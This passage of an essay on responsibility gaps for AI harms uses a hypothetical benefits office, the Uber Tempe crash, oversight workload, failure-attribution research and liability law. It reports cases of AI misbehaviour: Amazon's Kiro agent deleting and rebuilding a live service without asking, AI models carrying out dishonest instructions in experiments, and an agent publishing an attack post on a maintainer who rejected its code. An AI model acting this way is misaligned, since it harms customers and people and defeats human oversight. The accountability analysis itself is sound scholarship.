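Christian List, a philosopher who has written with Pettit on group agency, compares companies and AI systems as non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He thinks a company can itself bear responsibility if it can make moral judgements and act on them, and he tentatively says the same of suitably designed AI systems. For high-stakes uses, he recommends that regulators permit an autonomous system only if it functions as a moral agent or some arrangement transfers liability for it to someone else.

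If this is right about companies, a company can be culpable even when no individual is. Suppose that one team at the integrator knew that the data firm might someday send estimates, and another knew that the claims agents ignored labels. Neither team knew enough to foresee the harm, but the company had both pieces of information and could have combined them. It makes sense to blame the company for failing to do so. The same reasoning does not apply when the information is divided between the integrator and the data firm, because they have no common procedure for making decisions and so do not form a single agent.

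The proposal is much less promising for present AI systems. Goetze compares penalising a model during retraining to retraining a dangerous dog, which manages the animal but does not hold it responsible. Some of the disagreement is verbal. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) observes that writers mean different things by "responsibility" and "blameworthiness". Sparrow mainly asks whether a machine can deserve punishment, whereas Kiener asks who must explain and justify what they did. One could use "blameworthy" loosely enough to include the claims agents, but the claimants would still get neither compensation nor a sincere apology from them.

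Thompson objects that blaming organisations lets individuals escape responsibility. The integrator might pay a fine and pass the cost on to its customers, while the managers who set up the two teams keep their bonuses. Pettit replies that if only individuals can be responsible, people have a perverse incentive to organise themselves so that together they cause harm but none of them is fully to blame. This is a good reason to hold companies responsible as well as individuals, but not instead of them. The managers may still have to answer for keeping the teams apart.

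The three accounts differ on the responsibility of the people and organisations in the benefits case, even assuming every individual took reasonable care.

| Party | Kiener: who owes an answer | Goetze: who should take responsibility | List: whether the organisation could be culpable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its engineers, if they had to guard against wrong decisions about people | Its engineers, but their reasons are weak | No, because it had never heard of the office |
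| Data firm | The people who set up its agent | The same people | Only if its staff together knew how others would use the estimates |
| Integrator | Its designers and testers | The same people, with the strongest reasons | Yes, if its teams together knew enough to foresee the harm |
| Office | The managers who bought the product, and the reviewer | Chiefly the managers who put it to use | Yes, if its staff together knew enough |

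The accounts differ most about the reviewer. According to Kiener, the reviewer herself owes the claimants an answer because she approved the letters and her job was to catch mistakes. If the office is an agent in its own right, it can answer for the letters without her. According to Goetze, the reviewer has some reason to apologise as an employee, though less than someone who designed the system or chose to use it.

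### Whether a gap would matter

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, identifies a group of writers who accept that technology creates responsibility gaps but see little reason for concern. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is also sceptical, arguing that pessimists have not made clear when gaps occur and still have to explain what is so bad about them if they do occur. He considers the worries that gaps have harmful consequences and that they would make the use of autonomous weapons unjust.

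His challenge has some force in the benefits case. The claimants need their payments back, compensation for any rent they missed, and a system that doesn't do this again. The office could provide all of that without finding anyone to blame. It could also require its suppliers by contract to test their products. If the office does all of this, a gap in culpability matters little to the claimants. But his argument identifies no one as responsible if the office fails to do so.

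In 2016, the legal philosopher John Danaher warned of a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for harm but no one deserves it. This concern doesn't depend on what victims need. As Oimann and Tollon recount his argument in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), psychological research shows that people have an innate desire to see someone punished for harm. Robots will cause more of the harm as they take over more activities, but they are not suitable targets for punishment, and their makers and users will often not deserve it. Even if the head of the office answered every question and paid every claimant, some claimants might still want someone to suffer for what happened.

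Steven Kraaijeveld, an ethicist, replied that these intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame, and that people can partly control them. Da Silva distinguishes the retribution gap from the responsibility gap, because an unsatisfied urge to punish does not show that responsibility is missing. Both points seem right, but Danaher's practical worry remains, since people also act on unjustified desires. They may demand a scapegoat, and an office under pressure from angry claimants and the press could find it easier to dismiss the reviewer than to explain a miscommunication between two software agents. The dismissal would satisfy the desire for punishment without changing who is culpable.

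### An older dispute about resentment

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made little progress because it repeats an older one. In 1962 the philosopher Peter Strawson described what he called reactive attitudes, feelings such as resentment that people have in response to how others treat them. Philosophers have since disagreed about whether being responsible is more basic than being held responsible. Some say that a person is responsible because she has certain capacities, such as control, and that other people's resentment is at best evidence of this. Others say that to be responsible is to be held responsible, as long as people's reactions are fitting. Without that condition, young children would become responsible as soon as most people started to blame them.

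Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors for signs of whether they put capacities or people's practices first. Sparrow and Heather Roff, who also writes about weapons, put capacities first and find a gap. Danaher, Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich also put capacities first, but Oimann and Tollon read all three as sceptical of the gap. Himmelreich, for instance, argues that a commander who cannot control what an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk. The only two who start from practices, Tigard and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, deny that there is a gap.

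This helps explain why Sparrow and Tigard seem to talk past each other. Suppose the claimants resent the office. Sparrow would ask whether anyone there could have controlled or predicted what the software did. Tigard would ask what the claimants can reasonably demand from the office and how it should respond. He could find the office responsible without settling Sparrow's question.

Oimann and Tollon cite a dozen psychological studies as evidence that people tend to attribute moral responsibility to machines. One of them, *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), gathered evidence from the United States, Japan and Germany. This tendency is awkward for the view that reactions come first, because if reactions settle who is responsible, Tigard may have to consider whether people should blame the claims agents. He could say that resenting software is not fitting because it cannot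 understand the complaint, but then he would be relying on a capacity, as his opponents do.

The diagnosis doesn't explain every disagreement. Sparrow and Himmelreich both put capacities first but still disagree about the gap, because they disagree about how much control is enough. Much of the dispute between Matthias and Porter was also about this. Kiener is hard to place in either group because he bases answerability on causing a harm and having had a duty to guard against it.

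### Changing the concept

If people's existing concept of responsibility doesn't suit AI, they could deliberately revise it, which philosophers call conceptual engineering. Himmelreich and the philosopher Sebastian Köhler proposed this for responsibility in 2022, arguing that people can decide what role the concept ought to play. Veluwenkamp does something similar by dividing the responsibility gap into two concepts.

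Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots make the need for revision especially clear. His main example is a future home assistant that adapts to its owner over a year of conversation. When a person promises something, she owes it to the listener in particular, and when she says something false, she owes the listener an apology or an excuse. A chatbot produces sentences that look like statements and promises but doesn't seem able to owe anyone anything. Löhr thinks this gap would remain even if Tigard were right about cars and weapons. A car crash may simply be an accident, but a promise creates an obligation, so someone must owe what was promised.

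Other writers treat the chatbot as a proxy for its owner, who would then owe whatever it promised. Löhr rejects this because users cannot make sense of their conversations without attributing the commitments to the chatbot itself. Either chatbots do not really make statements and promises, and people lack words for what they do, or the concept of responsibility must be broadened to include chatbots. He prefers to broaden the concept.

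The case for a broader concept of responsibility is weaker at a public office than in a home. Suppose that a benefits office's chatbot promises a claimant that her payments will continue during a check, but the payments stop the next day. The office put the chatbot on its website to speak to claimants on its behalf, so it is natural to say that the office made the promise, as it would have if a clerk had written the same words. A broader concept might even leave the claimant worse off, if the office could tell her that the chatbot was responsible for the broken promise.

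## Why blame falls on the person nearest the machine

A benefits office that worries about responsibility gaps can have an employee approve every decision letter before it goes out, so that each decision has someone's name on it. If she has no practical way to tell a sound decision from a mistaken one, this fills the gap only nominally. Her approval does little to protect claimants, and it makes her the obvious person to blame when something goes wrong.

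Lawmakers encourage this arrangement. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require a person to oversee high-risk systems without ensuring that anyone can do it well. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But it doesn't limit how many decisions one overseer may handle. Htin also describes how people blame social workers for ignoring the data if they override predictive software and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow the software and it discriminates.

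### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to human operators who take the blame for automated systems they barely control. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, and Elish thinks this can happen without anybody intending it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. They gave less attention to the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace on other planes, or to the controls, which gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing.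 The rules for certifying autopilots also favour blaming the pilot, because an autopilot that gives the pilot a specified time to take over counts as working correctly even if the handover goes badly.

Elish does not claim that operators in such cases are blameless. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But they had to infer the reactor's water level from the level in a different tank, which misled them.

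Some accidents do not produce a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had been at work for months before the story became public. An operator is more likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident, when reporters know who was at the controls but not yet who designed them.

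### The crash in Tempe

Elish's main example from AI is the death of Elaine Herzberg on March 18, 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber self-driving test car hit her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as a backup. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

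| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers a collision course and holds back its response for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Turns the wheel at 0.02 seconds |

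The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people. Every time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not warn Vasquez when the delay began.

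Vasquez was not watching the road. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards where she had put a phone, and records showed her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

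The investigators also found many problems at Uber. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to run both systems together.

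A few months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The unit that ran the tests had no safety division. Its managers could review video of the drivers but seldom did, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. The managers knew that drivers used their phones, because they had caught 18 drivers doing it between April 2017 and February 2018.

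The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, but prosecutors do, and they declined to charge Uber. According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, while Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer told the judge that a crash had been inevitable with only one person in the car.

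Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. Watching the road was her job, she had enough time to act, and she deserves some blame if she was watching television instead. But the managers had good reason to expect distracted drivers, and they removed the second person who might have noticed. Several people could have foreseen and prevented the death, so the Tempe crash left no responsibility gap, but only Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, faced a criminal penalty.

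Something similar can happen when software does the damage. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service that tracks cloud costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking anyone, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed this to "user error", saying an engineer's permissions were too broad. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) objects that the engineer could not interrupt the agent. Amazon was right that the permissions were a mistake. But it also had a rule that two people must approve such changes, and nobody had extended the rule to AI agents, which was a failure of management rather than a user error.

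### Experiments on blame and delegation

Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) tested the idea by asking participants to divide the blame for imaginary crashes. In each crash, a car killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control, one as main driver and the other as backup. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the person more.

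Tempe was a crash of the second kind, since the software and the driver both failed. But the participants read only short descriptions, without the kind of detail about the company that the NTSB later published, so the experiment is better evidence of first reactions than of what people would think after an investigation. First reactions matter most, though, for Elish's idea that operators are most exposed to blame just after an accident.

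Delegating to a machine may also change how people behave before anyone gets hurt. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) had participants report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers, so they could earn money by lying. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine that did the reporting, about 75 percent were honest. When they only had to set the machine a general goal, such as accuracy or profit, between 12 and 16 percent were honest.

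A general goal lets people get a dishonest result without asking for one. In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and AI models were far more likely than human agents to carry out the fully dishonest ones. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

A manager at the benefits office who would never tell a caseworker to cut off people who qualify might still tell a claims agent to minimise overpayments. The experiments involved small sums and no victim who might lose a home, so the effect could be weaker in a real office. If it does carry over, the manager who set the goal will have no direct part in sending the letters, which will carry the reviewer's signature.

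### More decisions than anyone can check

Vasquez could have done her job better. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe reviewers who would fail however hard they tried. Their subject is software development, where AI agents write code, automated checks test it, and a person has to approve each change. There is a responsibility vacuum when a decision takes effect although nobody had both of the following:

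- **authority**, the formal right to make the decision;
- **capacity**, the ability to work out in the time available what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong.

This vacuum comes from the workload, whereas the responsibility voids of formal models come from the rules for combining people's actions. Romanchuk and Bondar use *G* for the rate at which agents produce decisions and *H* for the rate at which a person can properly check them. Agents can work in parallel, so *G* can grow almost without limit, while *H* grows at best in proportion to the number of staff.

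Suppose a benefits reviewer works 480 minutes a day and needs 4 minutes to check a letter, so she can check 120 a day. If the claims agents draft 1,200, *G* is ten times *H* and she has 24 seconds for each letter. She still approves them all, and the office's records do not distinguish a 24-second approval from a careful one. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the same pressure in medicine, where software that helps a clinician read scans may also bring her many more of them, while her nominal responsibilities stay the same.

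Romanchuk and Bondar argue that beyond some ratio of *G* to *H*, checking stops influencing the decision, and the reviewer approves whatever has passed the automated checks. Organisations usually respond to failures by adding more of these checks, which Romanchuk and Bondar say can make the problem worse. A green tick is quicker to read than a case file, so a reviewer who is short of time reads the ticks. If her screen shows five ticks and each takes 3 seconds, she has 9 of her 24 seconds left for the claim itself, and eight ticks would leave her none. Over time, reviewers may also get out of the habit of opening the files.

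This follows only if a person still has to approve every letter. If the office trusted a check enough to release 1,080 letters without review, the reviewer would again have 4 minutes for each of the other 120. The paper also has no data. Enough work would overwhelm any number of reviewers, but this doesn't show that a given office has reached that point. An office could find out by adding test letters with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

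Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that beyond the limit, responsibility becomes "structurally undefined". This gives the reviewer a strong excuse, much better than Vasquez's. But a manager decided to send 1,200 letters a day past one employee, and simple arithmetic would have shown that she could not check them. The manager may know nothing about any particular letter and still be to blame for how the office approved them all.

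### What real oversight requires

Reviewers can do better than this if their employers let them. Medsker and Virmani say that a reviewer needs to know why an agent proposes an action, what data it used and whether anyone can undo the result. She also needs time to consider this before the agent acts, and a power to refuse that is built into the system, because an agent may ignore a written policy. In the benefits case, this would mean showing the reviewer which incomes were estimates and preventing the software from stopping a payment without her approval.

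Even then, she might trust the software too much. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, but every participant followed it instead of taking a clearly marked exit. One remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. For example, a judge could write down her reasons before seeing a defendant's risk score, and then have to reconcile the two if they differ. Htin also wants employers to teach staff how a system fails as well as how to use it.

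None of this helps if the task is beyond human ability. Some medical software finds patterns in scans that no doctor can see, even with an extra ten minutes. A doctor can still compare the software's past results with patients' later outcomes, but that checks the system rather than one diagnosis.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend a broader standard called meaningful human control. The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and they use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven. It has two conditions:

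1. **Tracking.** The whole system, including the people and organisations in it, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it.
2. **Tracing.** For each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system knows enough about what it can and cannot do. The same person also understands that others may fairly hold her responsible for it, and is capable of living up to that role.

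The Uber car failed the first condition because it did not respond properly to a person crossing the road. It is doubtful whether Vasquez met the second. She had learned about the software's limits in training, but people are bad at monitoring a machine for hours when they seldom have to intervene. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci intend the tracing condition to prevent both this kind of scapegoating and the opposite result, in which everyone escapes blame for an avoidable accident.

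Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the tracking condition to look beyond the driver. Uber tested unfinished features on public roads because it wanted to develop its technology quickly, and Arizona's authorities allowed this because they wanted to attract technology companies. Both sets of plans helped determine what the car did that night. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore think both parties bear some blame, at least at first sight, and owe Herzberg's family and the public an explanation.

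The difficulty is deciding which reasons count as "relevant". One of Uber's reasons was to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car responded to it very well. To say that the car tracked the wrong reasons, one must already have decided that a pedestrian's life matters more than a smooth ride. That judgment is easy in the Tempe case but harder in a benefits office, where the state wants fewer overpayments and claimants want to keep their homes. The theory gives no method for weighing these aims against each other.

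### Responsibility for a whole batch

Meaningful human control does not require a person to approve every action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow that a self-driving car in its own lane, with readable signs and predictable traffic, might meet the standard with nobody supervising it. Their account is therefore compatible with one of Romanchuk and Bondar's proposed remedies, making someone responsible for a batch of decisions or for the whole system. Romanchuk and Bondar also give two alternatives. An organisation can keep the number of decisions within what its staff can check, which in the example means hiring nine more reviewers or sending 120 letters a day. Or it can let the system act alone and accept liability itself, without holding any individual responsible for particular decisions.

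Suppose the office puts the reviewer in charge of the day's batch. She spends her 480 minutes checking 120 letters chosen at random from the 1,200, four minutes on each, and holds the rest until she has finished. If 60 of the 1,200 are wrong and she can recognise a wrong letter when she checks it, she should find about six. The chance that she finds none is less than 1 in 500. If she had checked all 1,200 at 24 seconds each, she might well have missed all 60.

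Sampling is much worse at catching rare mistakes. If only six of the 1,200 letters were wrong, she would miss all six slightly more than half the time. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that this kind of ownership means accepting some risk across the batch, but the claimants whose letters nobody read bear that risk. The office would still need a safeguard for them, such as waiting for a reply before it stops a payment.

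The new role could also become another moral crumple zone unless the batch owner can stop a batch, reduce the volume and get the evidence behind a decision, even when her manager is in a hurry. She could not have found a mistake by spending four minutes with the original screen, because it showed every income as confirmed. She would have had to ask for the payslips. After finding the first mistake, she would also have needed to know which other letters relied on estimates, information the claims agents had failed to pass on.

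## Tracing a harm through a chain of AI agents

Someone can be responsible for a stopped payment even if nobody can ever find out. For example, a manager at the integrator might have watched the claims agents mistake estimates for payslips during testing, shipped the product and deleted the test results. In another case, investigators might reconstruct every message between the agents and learn that everyone took reasonable care. Better records would expose the manager, but in the second case they could only confirm that nobody was to blame.

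### Following one letter backwards

Suppose one claimant appeals and an investigator works back from her letter. The investigator needs records made at the time, because an agent may act differently when it repeats the same task.

| Step, working backwards | What someone must have recorded | What the investigator would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves the letter | Who approved it, when, and what her screen showed | The income appeared as confirmed |
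| A claims agent concludes that the income is too high | Its instructions, the model version, and everything it received and produced | The agent received the label "estimate" but did not pass it on |
| That agent queries the data firm | Which tool it called, its exact request and the unedited reply | The data firm had marked the figure |
| The data firm's agent fills in a missing payslip | The agent's version, when its behaviour changed, and who approved the change | The estimates began without notice to anyone |
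| The office puts the agents to work | Who authorised them, and for which tasks | Whether a manager had let them treat outside figures as final |

The second row matters most here. If the integrator had kept only its agents' outputs, the investigator would see a claims agent reporting a confirmed income. She would probably conclude that the data firm had passed off a guess as a fact.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much such omissions matter. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems and recorded each step's agent, full input, output and tool use, along with the system's configuration and design. With the full record, one automated method identified the right agent in 66 percent of cases and the exact step in 30 percent. Without the inputs and the information about the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. Because they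 were debugging systems they ran themselves, their records don't include who authorised each agent, which an investigator dealing with several companies would also need to know.

### How often software finds the right step

A log can run to more than a hundred steps, so developers would like software to find the fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether language models could do this. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer real-world questions. Three experts marked the decisive error in each log, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were initially unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

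The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent, with 53.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 21 percent for random guessing. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2 percent, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

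Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards through the map. On the same dataset, it identified the responsible agent in 72.3 percent of cases and the exact step in 52.7 percent. Investigators sometimes don't know what the correct result would have been. Without that information, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 50 percent of the failures from automatically designed systems and 32.8 percent of those from a hand-built one. The benefits investigator would be better placed, since she could ask the claimant for her payslips to establish the correct result.

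Failures are still hard to trace in long logs. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, select the steps that seem connected to the final result and give a model a detailed record of those steps and a brief overview of the rest. On 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, the method at best identified the exact step at fault in 23.6 percent of cases and came within five steps of it in 36.2 percent.

Some published scores are far higher, but they come from failures that researchers caused on purpose. *ReCast* (2026) describes one such collection, Who&When Pro, whose creators made each of its 12,326 failed runs by inserting an error into a successful run, so they knew the cause. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that found the exact step in 90.9 percent of the text-based runs. On two sets of natural failures, the same approach scored 27.1 and 37.5 percent, but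 it also had far fewer examples to learn from.

Inserted errors can be detected without looking at the rest of the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that read the reasoning at each step in isolation. It found the faulty step in 95 to 100 percent of runs from two of the systems in Who&When Pro. A program can therefore get a high score without checking whether a step was wrong given what came before it, which is what the benefits investigator needs to know.

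The scores on natural failures are high enough to help an engineer, who can test a suggested repair, but too low to justify disciplining anyone. The office's one advantage is that the same fault produced several hundred letters. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods usually identified the agents that failed most often across many runs. Analyzing the letters together could therefore identify the right company, unless the software makes the same mistake about every letter.

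These researchers call the agent at fault the "responsible agent", but they mean the part that needs repair. They disagree about which part that is when there are several mistakes. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues choose a later one if another component was supposed to catch the first mistake and missed it. If the benefits reviewer counted as such a component, their rule could select her, even though the software had hidden the evidence. That may help an engineer decide which check to improve, but using the rule to assign blame would create another moral crumple zone.

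### Identifiers, permissions and logs

The investigator also has to connect each agent to a person or company. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. If the data firm's replies carried an identifier, the integrator would know which agent had sent them and who operated it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people should also sign for the powers they give an agent. The scheme extends the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. A manager at the benefits office could issue a signed credential that allowed a claims agent to request incomes and draft letters, but not to stop payments. The data firm could check the credential before replying, and an investigator could check it later. A valid signature would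 prove that the manager gave the permission, but not that she understood what the agent might do with it.

Activity logs record what happened next, but they also expose some private information. A log detailed enough to explain the letters would contain the incomes of everyone on housing support. The office would have to limit who could read the log and decide when to delete it, keeping it long enough for claimants to appeal.

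An ordinary log is also weak evidence in a dispute between companies, because whoever keeps it can change it. The integrator could delete the word "estimate" from its copy of the data firm's replies and then blame the data firm.

### Audita

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system that makes such tampering detectable and then calculates who contributed to a harm. It works as follows:

1. Every participant, human or AI, signs each message and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The system seals the messages in batches, so that later changes show.
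2. The operator defines the harm, such as "the office stops a payment to someone who is entitled to it".
3. The software discards messages whose effects never reached the harm.
4. It works out which of the remaining messages made a difference, and confirms this by rerunning events without them.
5. It checks whether each participant broke a duty that someone had registered in advance.

The fourth step gives each participant a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. The degree is 1 divided by the total number of messages that would have to change together to prevent the harm or that the test holds fixed. If the estimate, the claims agent's conclusion and the reviewer's approval were each necessary for a letter, all three get a degree of 1. If two reviewers approved the letter and either approval was enough, each reviewer gets ½. Unlike the shares in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem, these degrees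 do not have to add up to 1. In the kinds of cases Du and Chen tested, the method agrees with the legal NESS test.

Audita classes a participant as culpable only if it broke a duty and helped cause the harm. The word usually also implies that the participant deserves blame, but a claims agent can meet both conditions without being able to deserve blame.

Du and Chen rely on three assumptions, and the benefits office would struggle to meet the first two. First, investigators must be able to rerun the system exactly, which is impossible if the developer hosts the model and has since changed it. Repeated runs would then provide only statistical evidence. Second, all influence between participants must pass through the recorded channel. The data firm would have to join the scheme, and the record would not show a manager telling the reviewer in the corridor to hurry up. Third, nobody must steal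 the participants' signing keys.

In one set of tests, Du and Chen introduced faults as a team of language models solved school mathematics problems. They then measured how far each method's verdict was from the true degrees of responsibility. A language model that read the log and named one culprit had an average error of 0.589. Audita's error was 0.159, without access to the correct answers, and the best rival method's was 0.223.

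The other tests used simulated robot accidents modelled on public accident records. In 300 accidents without a culprit, Audita never named one, whereas language models always did, even when the instructions offered "none" as an answer. Du and Chen also simulated 600 incidents in which insiders with valid keys made an innocent participant a real cause of the harm. Audita reported the participant's involvement every time but never classed the participant as culpable.

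These are good results for a difficult problem, but Du and Chen judged every method by the definition of responsibility that Audita calculates, which favors Audita. They have not yet tested it on physical robots or on systems in commercial use. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita found the right agent in 40.8 percent of cases and the exact step in 32.1 percent, roughly the same as language models working alone.

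The verdicts also depend heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 percent of cases. If the integrator had registered a duty to keep the label on every figure, its claims agent would have breached that duty. Without it, Audita might report that every agent had helped cause the letters but none was culpable. In the benefits case, no company regarded the link between the agents as its job, so probably none of them would have registered a duty to keep the label.

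### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

A company can require its own agents to keep records, but it has no such power over another company's agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government's industry department, sort systems by how much authority the organisations share:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent.
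- **Federated governance.** Several organisations use a shared environment under agreed rules, and none controls the whole.
- **Open environments.** Agents operate on public infrastructure with no central authority.

The report warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. At each step down the list, more of the controls depend on other organisations or on public infrastructure. The report identifies who could act on each risk but makes no policy recommendations.

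The integrator governs its own claims agents, so it could have logged everything they received. To trace the estimates to their source, it also needed the data firm's cooperation. It should have secured that before the two systems began exchanging data, by making shared logs and notice of changes a condition of the contract. After several hundred wrong letters, the data firm would have had a good reason to refuse.

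In an open environment, there may be nobody to sign a contract with, as Scott Shambaugh discovered in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. His account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes how he closed a code contribution from an AI agent because the project required a human contributor who understood the changes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people operate agents from their own computers. The agent researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

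Shambaugh could see the agent's account but not who was behind it. He wrote that whoever deploys such an agent is responsible in theory, but that in practice there is no way to find out whose computer it runs on. The operator later contacted him anonymously and called the agent a social experiment. According to Shambaugh's follow-up account, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

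This was probably not a responsibility gap, because even if the operator's story is true, letting an agent publish posts about real people without reading them is an obvious risk. But Shambaugh had no way to make the operator answer for it. He got an explanation only because the operator chose to offer one, and he could not check it against the agent's instructions.

A signed identifier would have helped him, but an operator who wants to stay anonymous has no reason to use one. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but only if they could tell agents from people. Otherwise, they might have to ask everyone for identification, including human volunteers who have good reasons to withhold their names.

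### When the record is complete

If the benefits office and its suppliers had kept every record in the table, signed and sealed, the claimant could learn that her payment stopped because an agent had treated an estimate as a payslip. The data firm could prove that it had marked the figure as an estimate. The integrator's engineers could repair the fault, and the office could find every other letter that relied on an estimate and restore the affected payments.

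The same records would also help to prove that everyone had taken reasonable care, if they had. When an agent follows all its duties and still gets a wrong answer, Du and Chen class the error as honest rather than culpable. They also prove that if careful conduct can still produce mistakes, no auditor who works only from the record can both clear everyone who kept to their duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

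Nobody is at fault for a harm that nobody could have foreseen, and more detailed logs don't change that. But they can affect who is to blame if the same harm happens again, because a repeat would be foreseeable.

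## How law assigns liability when fault cannot be found

A court can order a company to pay for a harm it could not have foreseen. The law has several ways to drop a condition for blame or replace it with something easier to prove, whereas Matthias and most of his critics look for someone who meets every condition.

| Legal device | What may be missing | What the claimant must show instead |
|---|---|---|
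| Negligence | Actual knowledge of the danger | A careful person would have known of it and acted differently |
| Strict product liability | Fault of any kind | The product was defective and caused the harm |
| Employer's liability | Fault or control on the employer's part | An employee did wrong in the course of the job |
| Joint and several liability | One party who caused the whole loss | The defendant is liable for the loss along with others |
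| Duty to disclose evidence | Records that only the defendant has | The claim is plausible |
| Presumption of defect or causation | Full proof of either | Simpler facts, such as an obvious malfunction |
| Insurance | A defendant with enough money | The policy covers the loss |

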